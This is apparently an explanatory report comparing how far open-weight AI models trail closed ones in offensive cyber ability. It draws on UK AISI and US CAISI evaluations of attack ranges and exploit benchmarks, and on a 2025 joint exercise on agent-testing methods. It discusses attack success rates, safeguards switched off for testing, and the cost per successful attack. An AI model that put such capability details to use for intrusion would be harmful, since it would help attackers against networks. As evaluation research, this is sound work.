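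Critics object that AISI doesn't tune its set-up for each open-weight model, although some of these models are sensitive to how a scaffold handles them. They also say that GLM-5.2 gets worse quickly as its context window fills, which would hurt it most on a long cyber range. Kimi K3 uses a lot of tokens, so under AISI's way of counting them it may reach the limit of 100 million while it is still making progress.

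Some evidence from other tests supports the critics. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, tested models on ten scenarios with flaws that Lebovic's team had found, including one that allowed account takeovers at a major American bank. GLM 5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6. But AISI rated its successor, GLM-5.2, as only about equal to Opus 4.6 on short tasks, and lower on AISI's ranges.

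The flaws weren't public, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. But ten scenarios from one team are a narrow sample, and Lebovic says they don't cover all of a model's abilities. The agents also had to find and exploit individual flaws rather than work through a whole network. The results are therefore better evidence against AISI's scores on short tasks than against its scores on ranges, where the critics' argument about long contexts applies most.

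Irregular, another tester, found the same weakness on long tasks that AISI did. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and found the model technically strong on short, well-defined tasks. But GLM-5.2 completed none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's suite of multi-stage attacks. It often surveyed the target or finished an early stage, then failed to build on that progress in later stages. Opus 4.6 and two other closed-weight models that Irregular considered similar to GLM-5.2 in overall cyber ability did better on the suite.

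This makes it less likely that the weakness comes only from a quirk of AISI's scaffold, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. If GLM-5.2 struggles because its context window fills up, a scaffold designed to handle that problem might get further with the same weights, and a skilled attacker would have a reason to build one.

The argument about tokens is weaker for GLM-5.2 than for Kimi K3. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which suggests it needed something other than more tokens. Kimi K3 might well have gone further with a higher token limit. But a higher limit would probably have helped many closed-weight models too, so the gap might have stayed much the same.

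AISI partly accepts the objection. It says that it made no specific effort to tune its set-up for the open-weight models, and that it therefore "likely slightly underestimates" the most they can do. AISI judged the shortfall to be slight but did not measure it. To do so, it would have to tune the set-up for one of these models and repeat the tests. It would also have to put similar effort into the closed-weight models, or the comparison would be unfair to them.

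The shortfall may also grow after a test, because people who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June can keep training it and building better scaffolds for it.

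## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

On 8 December 2026, AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model it had tested, performed about as well as Anthropic's closed-weight Claude Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges. Claude Mythos 5 dates from June, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October.

The institutes describe such results as a lag, the time between a closed-weight model's release and the release of a later open-weight model that matches it. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports a lag of about four and a half months for Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI had measured lags of four to seven months in July, and it concluded that the gap had broadly held.

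Moonshot launched the model as an online service but did not publish the weights until November. The lag was at least about five months if counted from then. November is the better date for defenders who worry about copies that nobody can monitor, because no such copies could exist until the weights were published.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Mythos 5

The first of the three ranges, Doing Life, is a small company network that follows basic security guidance. Every machine runs antivirus software, and the designers disabled the weaker login methods. Doing Life Advanced has stricter settings and starts the agent outside the network, with no password and only a vulnerable website to attack. The third range, Zero Energy, was AISI's hardest.

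Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro used the same scaffold and security tools. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and ran Kimi K3.1 Pro as released. Each attempt could use up to 200 million tokens, twice the usual limit for AISI's older cyber range, The Last Ones.

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life (23 steps) | completed 3 of 10, average step 20 | completed 2 of 10, average step 19 |
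| Doing Life Advanced | completed 1 of 10 | completed none, best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | completed none of 12 | completed none of 12 |

These numbers are too small to show that the models are equally good. On Doing Life, the exact 95% interval for the true success rate is 7% to 65% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 3% to 56% for Mythos 5, so either could be well ahead. The similar step averages make a large difference less likely. Both models failed Zero Energy, so that test can't show which is better. AISI also didn't test how well Kimi K3.1 Pro develops exploits, a skill in which its predecessor, Kimi K3, was far behind in July.

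The lag also depends on using Mythos 5 for comparison. Anthropic announced an earlier version, Mythos Preview, in April, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement over it on cyber benchmarks. If Mythos Preview would have done about as well on the new ranges, closed models reached this level in April and Kimi K3.1 Pro was about six months behind.

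On either count, the result helps answer a question AISI left open in July, when it said it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would reproduce April's large jumps. One open-weight model now seems to have done so, at least on ranges. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027. That fits AISI's estimate, since four to seven months from December is April to July.

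### Lag and distance

An open-weight model with a short lag can still fail tasks that the best closed models of the day solve consistently. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only a few months behind, but it failed all 12 of its attempts at Zero Energy. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run.

The gap in ability can grow while the lag in months stays the same. Suppose closed models improve by 50 points a month on CAISI's scale, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, and open-weight models trail by six months. The best closed model is then 300 points ahead, with about 5.6 times the odds. If closed models speed up to 100 points a month and the lag stays at six months, the gap grows to 600 points, or about 32 times the odds.

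Defenders need the time lag to know how long they have before an ability becomes freely available, while someone deciding whether an open-weight model is good enough to replace a closed one needs the distance in ability between them.

CAISI also estimates lag from trend lines. It plots each model's ability score against its release date and keeps only the frontier models, meaning those that scored higher than every earlier model from the same country. It then fits one straight line to the American models and another to the Chinese ones, starting from the release of OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to support reasoning. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines.

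Comparing trend lines is less sensitive to the timing of any single release than matching one model with another. But each line has few points, because few models set a new national record. A straight line also smooths over sudden jumps like those of April 2026.

CAISI's lines also compare countries rather than open and closed weights. The two comparisons have given similar results because the best Chinese models in CAISI's published evaluations have been open-weight. If an American company released the world's best open-weight model, the gap between open and closed models would shrink, but the lines would show China as far behind as before.

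### The gap in 2025

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in cybersecurity and software engineering, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. That December, CAISI added Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, with these results on two cyber benchmarks:

| Model | Weights | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
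|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | closed | 73.5% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | closed | 46.9% | 66.7% |
| gpt-oss | open | 49.5% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | open | 40.0% | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | open | 40.0% | 36.7% |

Kimi K2 Thinking came out about five and a half months after Opus 4 but scored lower on both tests, so its lag in cybersecurity was probably longer than that. This is consistent with AISI's internal tests, in which open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months.

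The results for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, show how risky it is to rely on one benchmark. The model beat Opus 4, released less than three months earlier, on Cybench but trailed it by more than 24 points on CVE-Bench.

### AISI's comparison of July 2026

AISI's July comparison was its first public estimate of the lag. AISI tested two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which were candidates for the most capable in cybersecurity when they came out. Each model got five attempts at each of 70 puzzles, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

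GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models released four months before it. AISI matched V4-Pro to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, uses the same results to place V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so by that estimate the lag is between five and eight months.

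Both open-weight models did worse on The Last Ones, a range where AISI gave each model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of cyber ability. AISI saw broadly similar results on its other ranges, but treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the puzzles because it has few ranges.

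AISI's "4 to 7 months" therefore describes GLM-5.2, which trailed by four months on puzzles and seven on ranges. V4-Pro must have trailed by more than seven months on The Last Ones, because it didn't match a seven-month-old model that was already behind the leaders.

The evidence that the gap has narrowed since 2025 comes mainly from the puzzles, where the lags were four and five months, compared with the older estimate of 6 to 10 months. GLM-5.2's lag on the range was almost seven months, which is within that estimate. With only two new models, AISI also can't tell a lasting change from the effect of a well-timed release.

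### CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro

CAISI also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. The two institutes used different tasks and ran the model on different servers, so their agreement makes a lag of about four months more believable, at least for short tasks.

GLM-5.2 matches closed models more closely on some benchmarks than on others. It solved 39.3% of the CTF-Archive-Diamond puzzles, while Opus 4.6 had solved 46% in CAISI's earlier tests. That difference could be due to chance, since each score has a standard error of about 3 points. GLM-5.2 was much further behind the leading closed models on ExploitBench, where it scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

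Across all subjects, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar in ability to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6.

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by about eight months across five subjects, and found it similar to GPT-5. CAISI's trend lines also showed the United States leading China by about eight months.

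### Kimi K3 before its weights came out

In their joint assessment of July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 and the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
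| ExploitBench flaws on which the model could run code of its choosing, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models. Its ExploitBench score is about what an agent could get by triggering every flaw without gaining any control, although its actual successes were probably more varied. Its lead over GLM-5.2 is a little uncertain, because GLM-5.2 had scored 3 points lower on the same benchmark in CAISI's own report.

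On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the most reliable closed models. The other nine reached about step 15, so the successful attempt raises its average number of steps. The gap in average steps probably understates the difference in skill, since the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed notes.

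The institutes didn't state a lag in months, but AISI's earlier results on The Last Ones allow a rough estimate. In April, Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22. Kimi K3, which launched about five months after Opus 4.6 and three months after Mythos Preview, averaged 17. Its lag on this range was therefore probably between three and five months. The lag might be longer on ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 scored below every closed model in CAISI's July results.

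Without the weights, the institutes ran only some of their tests, and they didn't explain the problem with the hosting. One concern may have been that running private puzzles on a service Moonshot controlled could expose the puzzles to the company. That would explain why the institutes used a public benchmark, though they also ran The Last Ones.

Kimi K3's overall cyber score was based only on the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, all in one program, while other models' scores also included tests of other skills. CAISI therefore gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error. If the model was unusually weak at developing exploits, its score understated its general cyber ability.

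The comparison is also hard for outsiders to check. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, points out that the institutes didn't name the American models behind the averages. Without the names, outsiders can't tell how old those models were or work out a lag from the averages.

AISI had planned to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were out. Moonshot has since released them, but neither institute appears to have published a fuller assessment. The results in their joint assessment, last updated on 12 August, are still labelled preliminary.

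The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse in cybersecurity than on general benchmarks. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have few examples of that skill to learn from.

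This is plausible, but the scores can't confirm it, because a company that put less effort into exploit development would get the same pattern. Testing Kimi K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench would at least show whether the weakness lasted.

### Why the same model gets different lags

The table shows how much the estimates for a single model can vary. Lags count from the model's launch.

| Open-weight model | Tests | Closest closed model | Lag |
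|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's puzzles | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's cyber benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's benchmarks in all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI's puzzles | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's benchmarks in five subjects | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones | below Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
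| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI's new ranges | Mythos 5 | 4.5 months |

How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends heavily on the type of task. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were both further behind on a long attack than on puzzles. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that the lag doesn't have to be longer on ranges, though AISI tested that model on different ranges from the other two.

Combining several subjects into one score can lengthen or shorten a model's estimated lag. GLM-5.2's weak result on PortBench lowers its overall score but doesn't affect its cyber score. Mathematics has little effect, because nearly every recent model scores above 95% on CAISI's mathematics tests. A model can therefore be four months behind in cybersecurity and six months behind overall, with both estimates correct.

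Token budgets can also change which closed model an open-weight model is matched to. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11. If AISI had used a much smaller budget and stopped both models there, it would have matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 and reported a lag of four months. Opus 4.6 pulled ahead with the larger budget. On the puzzles, a larger budget didn't change the matches.

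The last source of variation is the choice of reference model. Closed models come out at irregular intervals, so a small change in a score can move the lag by months. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. An open-weight model that scores halfway between them gets a lag more than two months longer if the tester matches it to Opus 4.5 instead of Opus 4.6. A lag of "4.3 months" is the exact time between two release dates, but the judgement that the two models perform about equally well is much less precise.

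### What the models cost to run

A lag also leaves out price, and here the open-weight models in AISI's July comparison had a clear advantage. AISI compared costs on the puzzles that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Pair | Closed model, per task | Open-weight model, per task | Closed model's cost relative to the open one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 | 2.5 times |
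| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 | 45 times |

On The Last Ones, Opus 4.5 cost about 71 times as much as V4-Pro for the same number of tokens. The ratio was smaller on the puzzles, which suggests V4-Pro needed more tokens than Opus 4.5 to solve the same tasks, although a different mix of input and output tokens could also explain it. All these figures use the developers' advertised prices, so AISI's actual costs may have differed.

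Much of V4-Pro's advantage comes from the low price of rereading text. In the price list CAISI used in May, DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens for new input but only $0.0145 for input its servers had recently processed. Most of an agent's tokens qualify for the lower price.

CAISI found a much smaller saving because it compared V4 Pro with a cheaper American model. It excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Switching to V4 Pro could save an Opus 4.5 user a great deal but might save a GPT-5.4 mini user little or nothing.

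Even that was a change from September 2025, when CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

AISI reported that each successful attempt by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, but gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5. The $42 appears to exclude the cost of failed attempts. If failed attempts cost the same, each success would cost about $140 on Doing Life, where three in ten attempts succeeded, and about $420 on the advanced version, where one in ten did. The true figures could be higher, since failed attempts usually cost more, but they would still be small sums for most criminal groups.

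### The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek and CAISI disagree about how far behind V4 Pro was. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's own data showed the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind.

The difference comes largely from the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored close to or slightly above Opus 4.6 on CAISI's science and mathematics benchmarks. It scored far below Opus 4.6 on three others: the CTF-Archive-Diamond puzzles (32% against 46%), PortBench (44% against 60%), and ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning (46% against 63%). CAISI estimated the 32% from a subset of the puzzles. PortBench isn't public, and CAISI used a version of ARC-AGI-2 that only a few outside parties may have seen.

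Outsiders can't check private tasks for mistakes or repeat the tests, so they have to trust CAISI on two of the three results that hurt V4 Pro most. But private tasks also protect against contamination, which happens when a model has seen a test's questions or answers in training. If a model does well on famous public tests and badly on new private ones, contamination may have raised its public scores. The model may also be worse at the skills the private tests measure, and readers can't tell which explanation is right from the scores alone.

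CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, which answers the charge that it picked them after seeing the results. But neither that commitment nor reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores shows whether the selection was fair. For example, CAISI weights its five subjects equally, and ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract reasoning test it reports scores for. That test may therefore count for as much as a fifth of the overall result, and a different weighting could change the estimated lag. If CAISI published its tests and weights before each evaluation, outsiders could check whether it chose the tests in advance and whether the selection was fair.

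Another reason for caution is that CAISI is a government agency judging its country's commercial rivals. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". His statement gives readers a reason to look for confirmation from someone else, though it doesn't show that CAISI's staff distorted their tests. The V4 Pro evaluation also includes results that favour DeepSeek, such as its higher mathematics scores and lower costs.

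AISI provides some independent evidence, though only on cybersecurity and as part of an allied government. It found that V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 on puzzles but scored below Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. Neither result supports DeepSeek's figure of a two-month lag, and the puzzle result doesn't support an eight-month lag either. For short cyber tasks, AISI's figure of five months is probably the best available, because it comes from 70 cyber tasks, while CAISI's estimate pools five subjects and reports only one current cyber benchmark for V4 Pro.

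## The 2025 joint exercise on agent testing

Many disagreements over how far open-weight models lag behind closed-weight ones come from testers' choices of tasks, budgets and settings. In 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (since renamed) ran a joint exercise to find out how much these choices affect agents' test results.

Nine of the Network's ten members took part. The United States did not (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026), although the cyber tests used software from its institute, CAISI. The Network published a summary in July 2025, when it met in Vancouver. The current version of the full report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* by Seah and colleagues, dates from January 2026.

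### Two earlier exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes had run a pilot in autumn 2024, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same tests to one open-weight model, Llama-3.1 405B. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that their scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ranged from 89.9% to 96.4%. The institutes shared code and transcripts and traced the gap to their token limits and to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text. Fixing these problems raised Singapore's score from 89.9% to 96.2%, which showed that differences in testing had caused most of the gap.

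The next exercise, in February 2025, was mainly about languages but included some cyber tasks. The UK institute ran Mistral Large, another open-weight model, on Cybench and on a benchmark developed by France, with a limit of 100 messages per attempt. The model tried each of the 40 Cybench tasks ten times in English and ten times in Korean, for a total of 800 attempts. It also tried each of the French benchmark's 13,000 prompts ten times, for a total of 130,000. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that members agreed on prompts and on the Inspect software beforehand, which saved them time comparing results.

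### Methods rather than rankings

The third exercise focused on improving methods for testing agents, "not ranking models", according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The organisers kept the models' names secret and labelled them A to F. This discourages readers from using the results to rank the models, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests on the same ones.

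The exercise had two strands. It included a mix of open- and closed-weight models overall, as noted in the summary, but both agents in the cyber strand, Models E and F, were open-weight. Their results therefore provide no evidence about the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity.

The closed-weight agent, Model A, took part only in the Singapore-led strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Model A and Model B, a smaller open-weight model, both attempted 156 simulated tasks in each of nine languages. To pass, a model had to handle the task safely without refusing harmless work. On average, Model A passed about 46% of tasks and Model B about 23%. The models differed in size as well as access, so the gap can't be attributed to open weights. AI judges disagreed with human reviewers on roughly a quarter of the results.

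### The design of the cyber tests

The UK led the cyber strand, which used the 40 tasks in Cybench, in a version written by CAISI, and the 79 easier puzzles in InterCode. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the tests.

They began with a baseline so that all three would start from the same set-up. Each model made ten attempts at each of the 119 tasks, or 1,190 attempts in total. The temperature was 0.7, each attempt was limited to 2.5 million tokens, and the models had tools for running Bash and Python.

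The institutes then changed one setting at a time and kept the rest constant:

| Setting | Baseline | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.55, 0.85, 1.0 and 1.15 |
| Token limit | 2.5 million | 5 million |
| Prompt | standard instructions | two versions with more guidance on reasoning |
| Tools | Bash and Python | no Bash tools, or no Python tool |

The prompt tests were an exception, because the institutes ran them, and a separate baseline for them, at a temperature of 1.0.

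Changing one setting at a time makes each setting's effect easy to identify, but it can miss effects that appear only when settings are combined. For example, a larger token limit might help an agent that stops early, but only with a prompt that gets it to continue.

Kenya, Canada and South Korea joined the analysis. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led the work also ran the models in all three exercises, while there is no record of Kenya or Canada running models in any of them. Public records don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose this arrangement. An institute that only reads transcripts can spot a suspicious failure but can't rerun the task to check it.

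### Benchmarks and prompts

In their HiBayES analysis, Seah and colleagues found that most settings had little effect on success compared with the choice of benchmark. The results of the prompt tests illustrate the difference in scale:

| Prompt | E on InterCode | F on InterCode | E on Cybench | F on Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.5% | 56.5% | 10.5% | 8.2% |
| Extra reasoning instructions | 62.0% | 55.6% | 9.0% | not given |
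| Step-by-step reasoning with a worked example | 62.8% | 50.8% | 10.0% | 7.7% |

With the baseline prompt, model E scored 57 percentage points lower on Cybench than on InterCode, and model F scored 48 points lower. On the same benchmark with the same prompt, the two models never differed by more than about 12 points, and changing the prompt never changed a score by more than 6 points. An agent's success rate therefore means very little unless the benchmark is named.

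The low Cybench scores also make it hard to detect whether a setting hurts performance. Halving E's success rate there would lower it by only about 5 percentage points, or two tasks out of 40. The finding that most settings hardly mattered is better supported on InterCode, where scores had room to rise or fall.

The baseline prompt did best in every comparison, but prompt choice had no statistically significant effect overall. The largest drop, 5.7 points for F on InterCode, amounts to four or five puzzles. The institutes had written several prompts, tried them on E and kept two. With so few alternatives tested, a better prompt could still exist for either model.

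E wrote more with the alternative prompts but scored slightly lower. Its successful attempts averaged about 16 messages with the baseline prompt and 19 with each alternative, while F's averaged 10 or 11 with every prompt.

### Removing tools

The institutes removed either the Bash tools or the Python tool from the scaffold to see how much the agents depended on them. They left Bash and Python installed on the test computer, and the instructions still mentioned the removed tools.

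The agents usually worked around the missing tool by starting Python from Bash or running Bash commands from a Python script. Scores fell, most sharply for E without the Bash tools, but neither removal had a statistically significant effect.

The detour used a lot of tokens. When the institutes removed the Python tool, E used 604 million more tokens on InterCode and F used 372 million more, which is about 760,000 more per attempt for E and 470,000 for F over 790 attempts. Seah and colleagues describe these as 13-fold and 120-fold increases, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. A 120-fold increase would mean that F had originally used about 3 million tokens on all 790 attempts, barely more than the token limit for a single attempt.

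This was a mild test because agents could still run both Python and Bash. Seah and colleagues suggest that future tests uninstall Python altogether or block Bash commands from inside it. Until then, the result is weak evidence that tools don't matter. It is better evidence that a success rate can hide the effect of a poor set-up, since an agent may reach the same answer using several times the resources.

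### Temperature

Temperature was the only setting with a significant effect, and only for Model E. As the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, E's average score on InterCode fell by about 39%, while the number of different tool messages it sent rose by about 142%. Model F did best at 0.55 but was much less sensitive to temperature.

The models' other sampling settings probably explain at least part of the difference. If a sensible next token is 1,000 times as likely as a particular nonsensical one at a temperature of 1, it is about 285,000 times as likely at 0.55 and about 400 times as likely at 1.15. Each nonsensical token is still unlikely at 1.15, but a model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and the small chances add up over a long attempt.

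F had two settings that cut off this tail of unlikely tokens. Its top_p was 0.95, and its top_k was 64, which limited sampling to the 64 most likely tokens. E had a top_p of 1 and no top_k, so any token could be sampled. The exercise therefore doesn't show whether E is inherently more sensitive to temperature than F. Testers would need to give both models the same cut-offs to find out.

The published findings also contradict each other on which model's accuracy fell. The statistical analysis, the temperature results and the study of tool messages all point to E. But the key findings at the end of the report say that F's accuracy fell and E was largely unaffected, and the July 2025 summary repeats this. Because the other three parts of the report agree, the two labels are almost certainly swapped in the key findings. Someone who compared only the summary with the sampling settings would conclude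 that cutting off unlikely tokens makes a model more sensitive to temperature, when the results suggest the opposite.

### Attempts and token limits

The uncertainty levelled off after about five attempts per task, so the institutes could have run 595 attempts per model and setting instead of 1,190 and got nearly the same precision.

To study the effect of the token limit, the institutes recorded whether each attempt at the 2.5 million and 5 million limits succeeded and how many tokens it used. They could then estimate the success rate at any smaller limit by counting only the successes that used no more tokens than that limit. For example, if an agent solved a puzzle after 400,000 tokens, the attempt counted as a success at a limit of 500,000 and a failure at 300,000. This method requires no new runs, but it assumes that the agent would have acted the same way under a smaller limit.

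Both success-rate curves flattened before 1 million tokens. On InterCode, model F had passed a 50% success rate at 125,000 tokens, and progress slowed for both models after about 150,000. On Cybench, the success rate had barely reached 5% by that point.

E reached the token limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, compared with 19% for F. Doubling the limit to 5 million produced almost no additional successes for E, so the 81% alone is not good evidence that E needed a larger budget. F was not run on Cybench at the higher limit, so the exercise doesn't show whether F would have succeeded more often with more tokens.

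Failed attempts were also much longer than successful ones. With the baseline prompt, failures averaged 133 messages and successes averaged 28, and failures typically took 3 to 15 times as long.

### Looping and giving up

The transcripts help to explain why extra tokens made so little difference. Analysts searched them for two signs that an agent was stuck.

The analysts measured two kinds of repetition. The first was making an identical tool call three or more times in a row, which happened in 28.9% of E's attempts and 12.4% of F's. The second was reasoning that hardly changed from one step to the next. To measure this, the analysts divided the amount of text that two neighbouring steps shared by the total amount of distinct text in both. For example, if each step had 20 distinct words and they shared 18, the two would contain 22 distinct words in total, and their similarity would be 18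 / 22, or 82%. The analysts counted reasoning as stagnant if the similarity was above 75%. This happened in 55.3% of E's attempts and 3.6% of F's.

F's weakness was that it often gave up. The scaffold included a tool for giving up, and F used it in about 40% of its failed attempts under the baseline prompt, compared with fewer than 10% for E. The alternative prompts changed F's rate only modestly, to between 27% and 43% depending on the prompt and benchmark. No variation removed the tool, so the results don't show how many more tasks F would have solved if it had been forced to continue.

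E used its extra tokens repeating itself, and F often stopped long before it had used its original budget. A larger budget helps only if the agent can recognise a failed approach and find another. The newer models in AISI and Irregular's later study made much better use of large budgets. The joint exercise also tested only one doubling of the budget, so its result describes E and F fairly on these puzzles but is a poor guide to the budget a stronger model needs.

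Some of the looping may have come from the set-up rather than the model. In the report's example of stagnant reasoning, E was trying to give up. It wrote that the system was "consistently unresponsive to tool calls", tried to use the give-up tool, failed, and tried again in nearly the same words. An automatic check counts this as stagnant reasoning, but a human reader would first ask why the tool didn't work.

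Other counts may also be misleading. In 33% of its attempts, F called a tool that didn't exist, compared with 2% for E. But F's missing tool was usually named "unknown", which could be a placeholder that the software inserted when it couldn't read the call.

The analysts also labelled 94.7% of failures and 47.8% of successes as containing hallucinations, meaning false or unjustified claims. Some of their examples are guesses at the flag, including one that the agent called a long shot. Because the label applies to so many successes, it can't explain much about why an agent failed.

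### Faults in the test environment

Agents can also fail because the test is broken. In one InterCode puzzle, the agent had to download a file, but the test computer couldn't find the website, so both models failed all ten attempts. The analysts then opened the same file in an ordinary browser.

In another puzzle, the instructions told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py". That mistake caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail, but it didn't always matter, since an agent could list the files and notice the right one.

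To see how common such faults were, the analysts searched the InterCode transcripts for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout". The phrases appeared in 13% of E's failed attempts and 40% of F's.

These percentages don't measure how often a fault caused a failure. An agent can also get a timeout on a working computer if it starts a calculation that would take a year. Both models used the same environment, so the threefold difference between them must come partly from what they tried to do. Seah and colleagues add that the affected tasks could still be solved in other ways and that more capable models would probably have solved them.

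Even so, the faults could affect the comparison between E and F. At a temperature of 1.0, E solved 67.5% of InterCode and F solved 56.5%. If the faults affected the same percentages of failures there, and every affected attempt would otherwise have succeeded, E's score would rise to about 72% and F's to about 74%. That assumption is extreme, but it means the faults were common enough, in principle, to reverse the two models' ranking.

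An AI model also scanned the transcripts for problems with the tasks. It found that agents had trouble reaching the internet in almost all of about 40 hard puzzles (those with a success rate below 50%), but in very few easy ones. Missing programs followed a similar pattern. The puzzles may have been hard because the agents lacked something they needed. But a failing agent is also more likely to try downloading another program, which would produce the same pattern. Testers could distinguish between the two explanations by installing the missing programs and running the hard puzzles again.

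### Three recommended practices

Seah and colleagues recommend trying different settings on a few representative tasks before a full test, then using the best settings for each model. The temperature results support this, since E would have scored much lower if the institutes had chosen 1.15. But if testers choose settings using the same tasks whose results they later report, a model can look better than it is.

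*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a later guide from the Network (now NAAIMES), suggests dealing with this by splitting a benchmark into two to five items for exploring, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. On Cybench, that would leave only 8 to 12 tasks for scoring, too few for a precise result. The guide calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and for a benchmark this small, testers would probably do better to tune on tasks from outside it.

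The report also recommends setting the token limit beyond the point where more tokens stop helping. It suggests finding that point in advance with a comparable model. For E and F, that point was below 1 million tokens, but Seah and colleagues warn that this may not hold for more capable models or other benchmarks.

Finally, they recommend making sure that agents have everything they need to complete each task. Testers should examine the tasks, the environment and the transcripts to confirm that success was possible, and consider leaving out tasks where faults repeatedly caused failures, but they need to apply the same exclusions to every model. If they removed only the faulty tasks that F had failed, F's score would rise for reasons unrelated to its ability.

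The evidence for these practices is limited, as the report acknowledges. The institutes tested two models and had time for only two alternative prompts and two changes of tools. The confidence intervals were wide even with ten attempts, especially once the analysts divided the results by setting. The AI scans of transcripts missed some problems and reported others that weren't there. The case for checking transcripts is the strongest of the three, because a single wrong file name shows that a benchmark can contain mistakes. The advice on token limits rests on two models that made poor use of their tokens.

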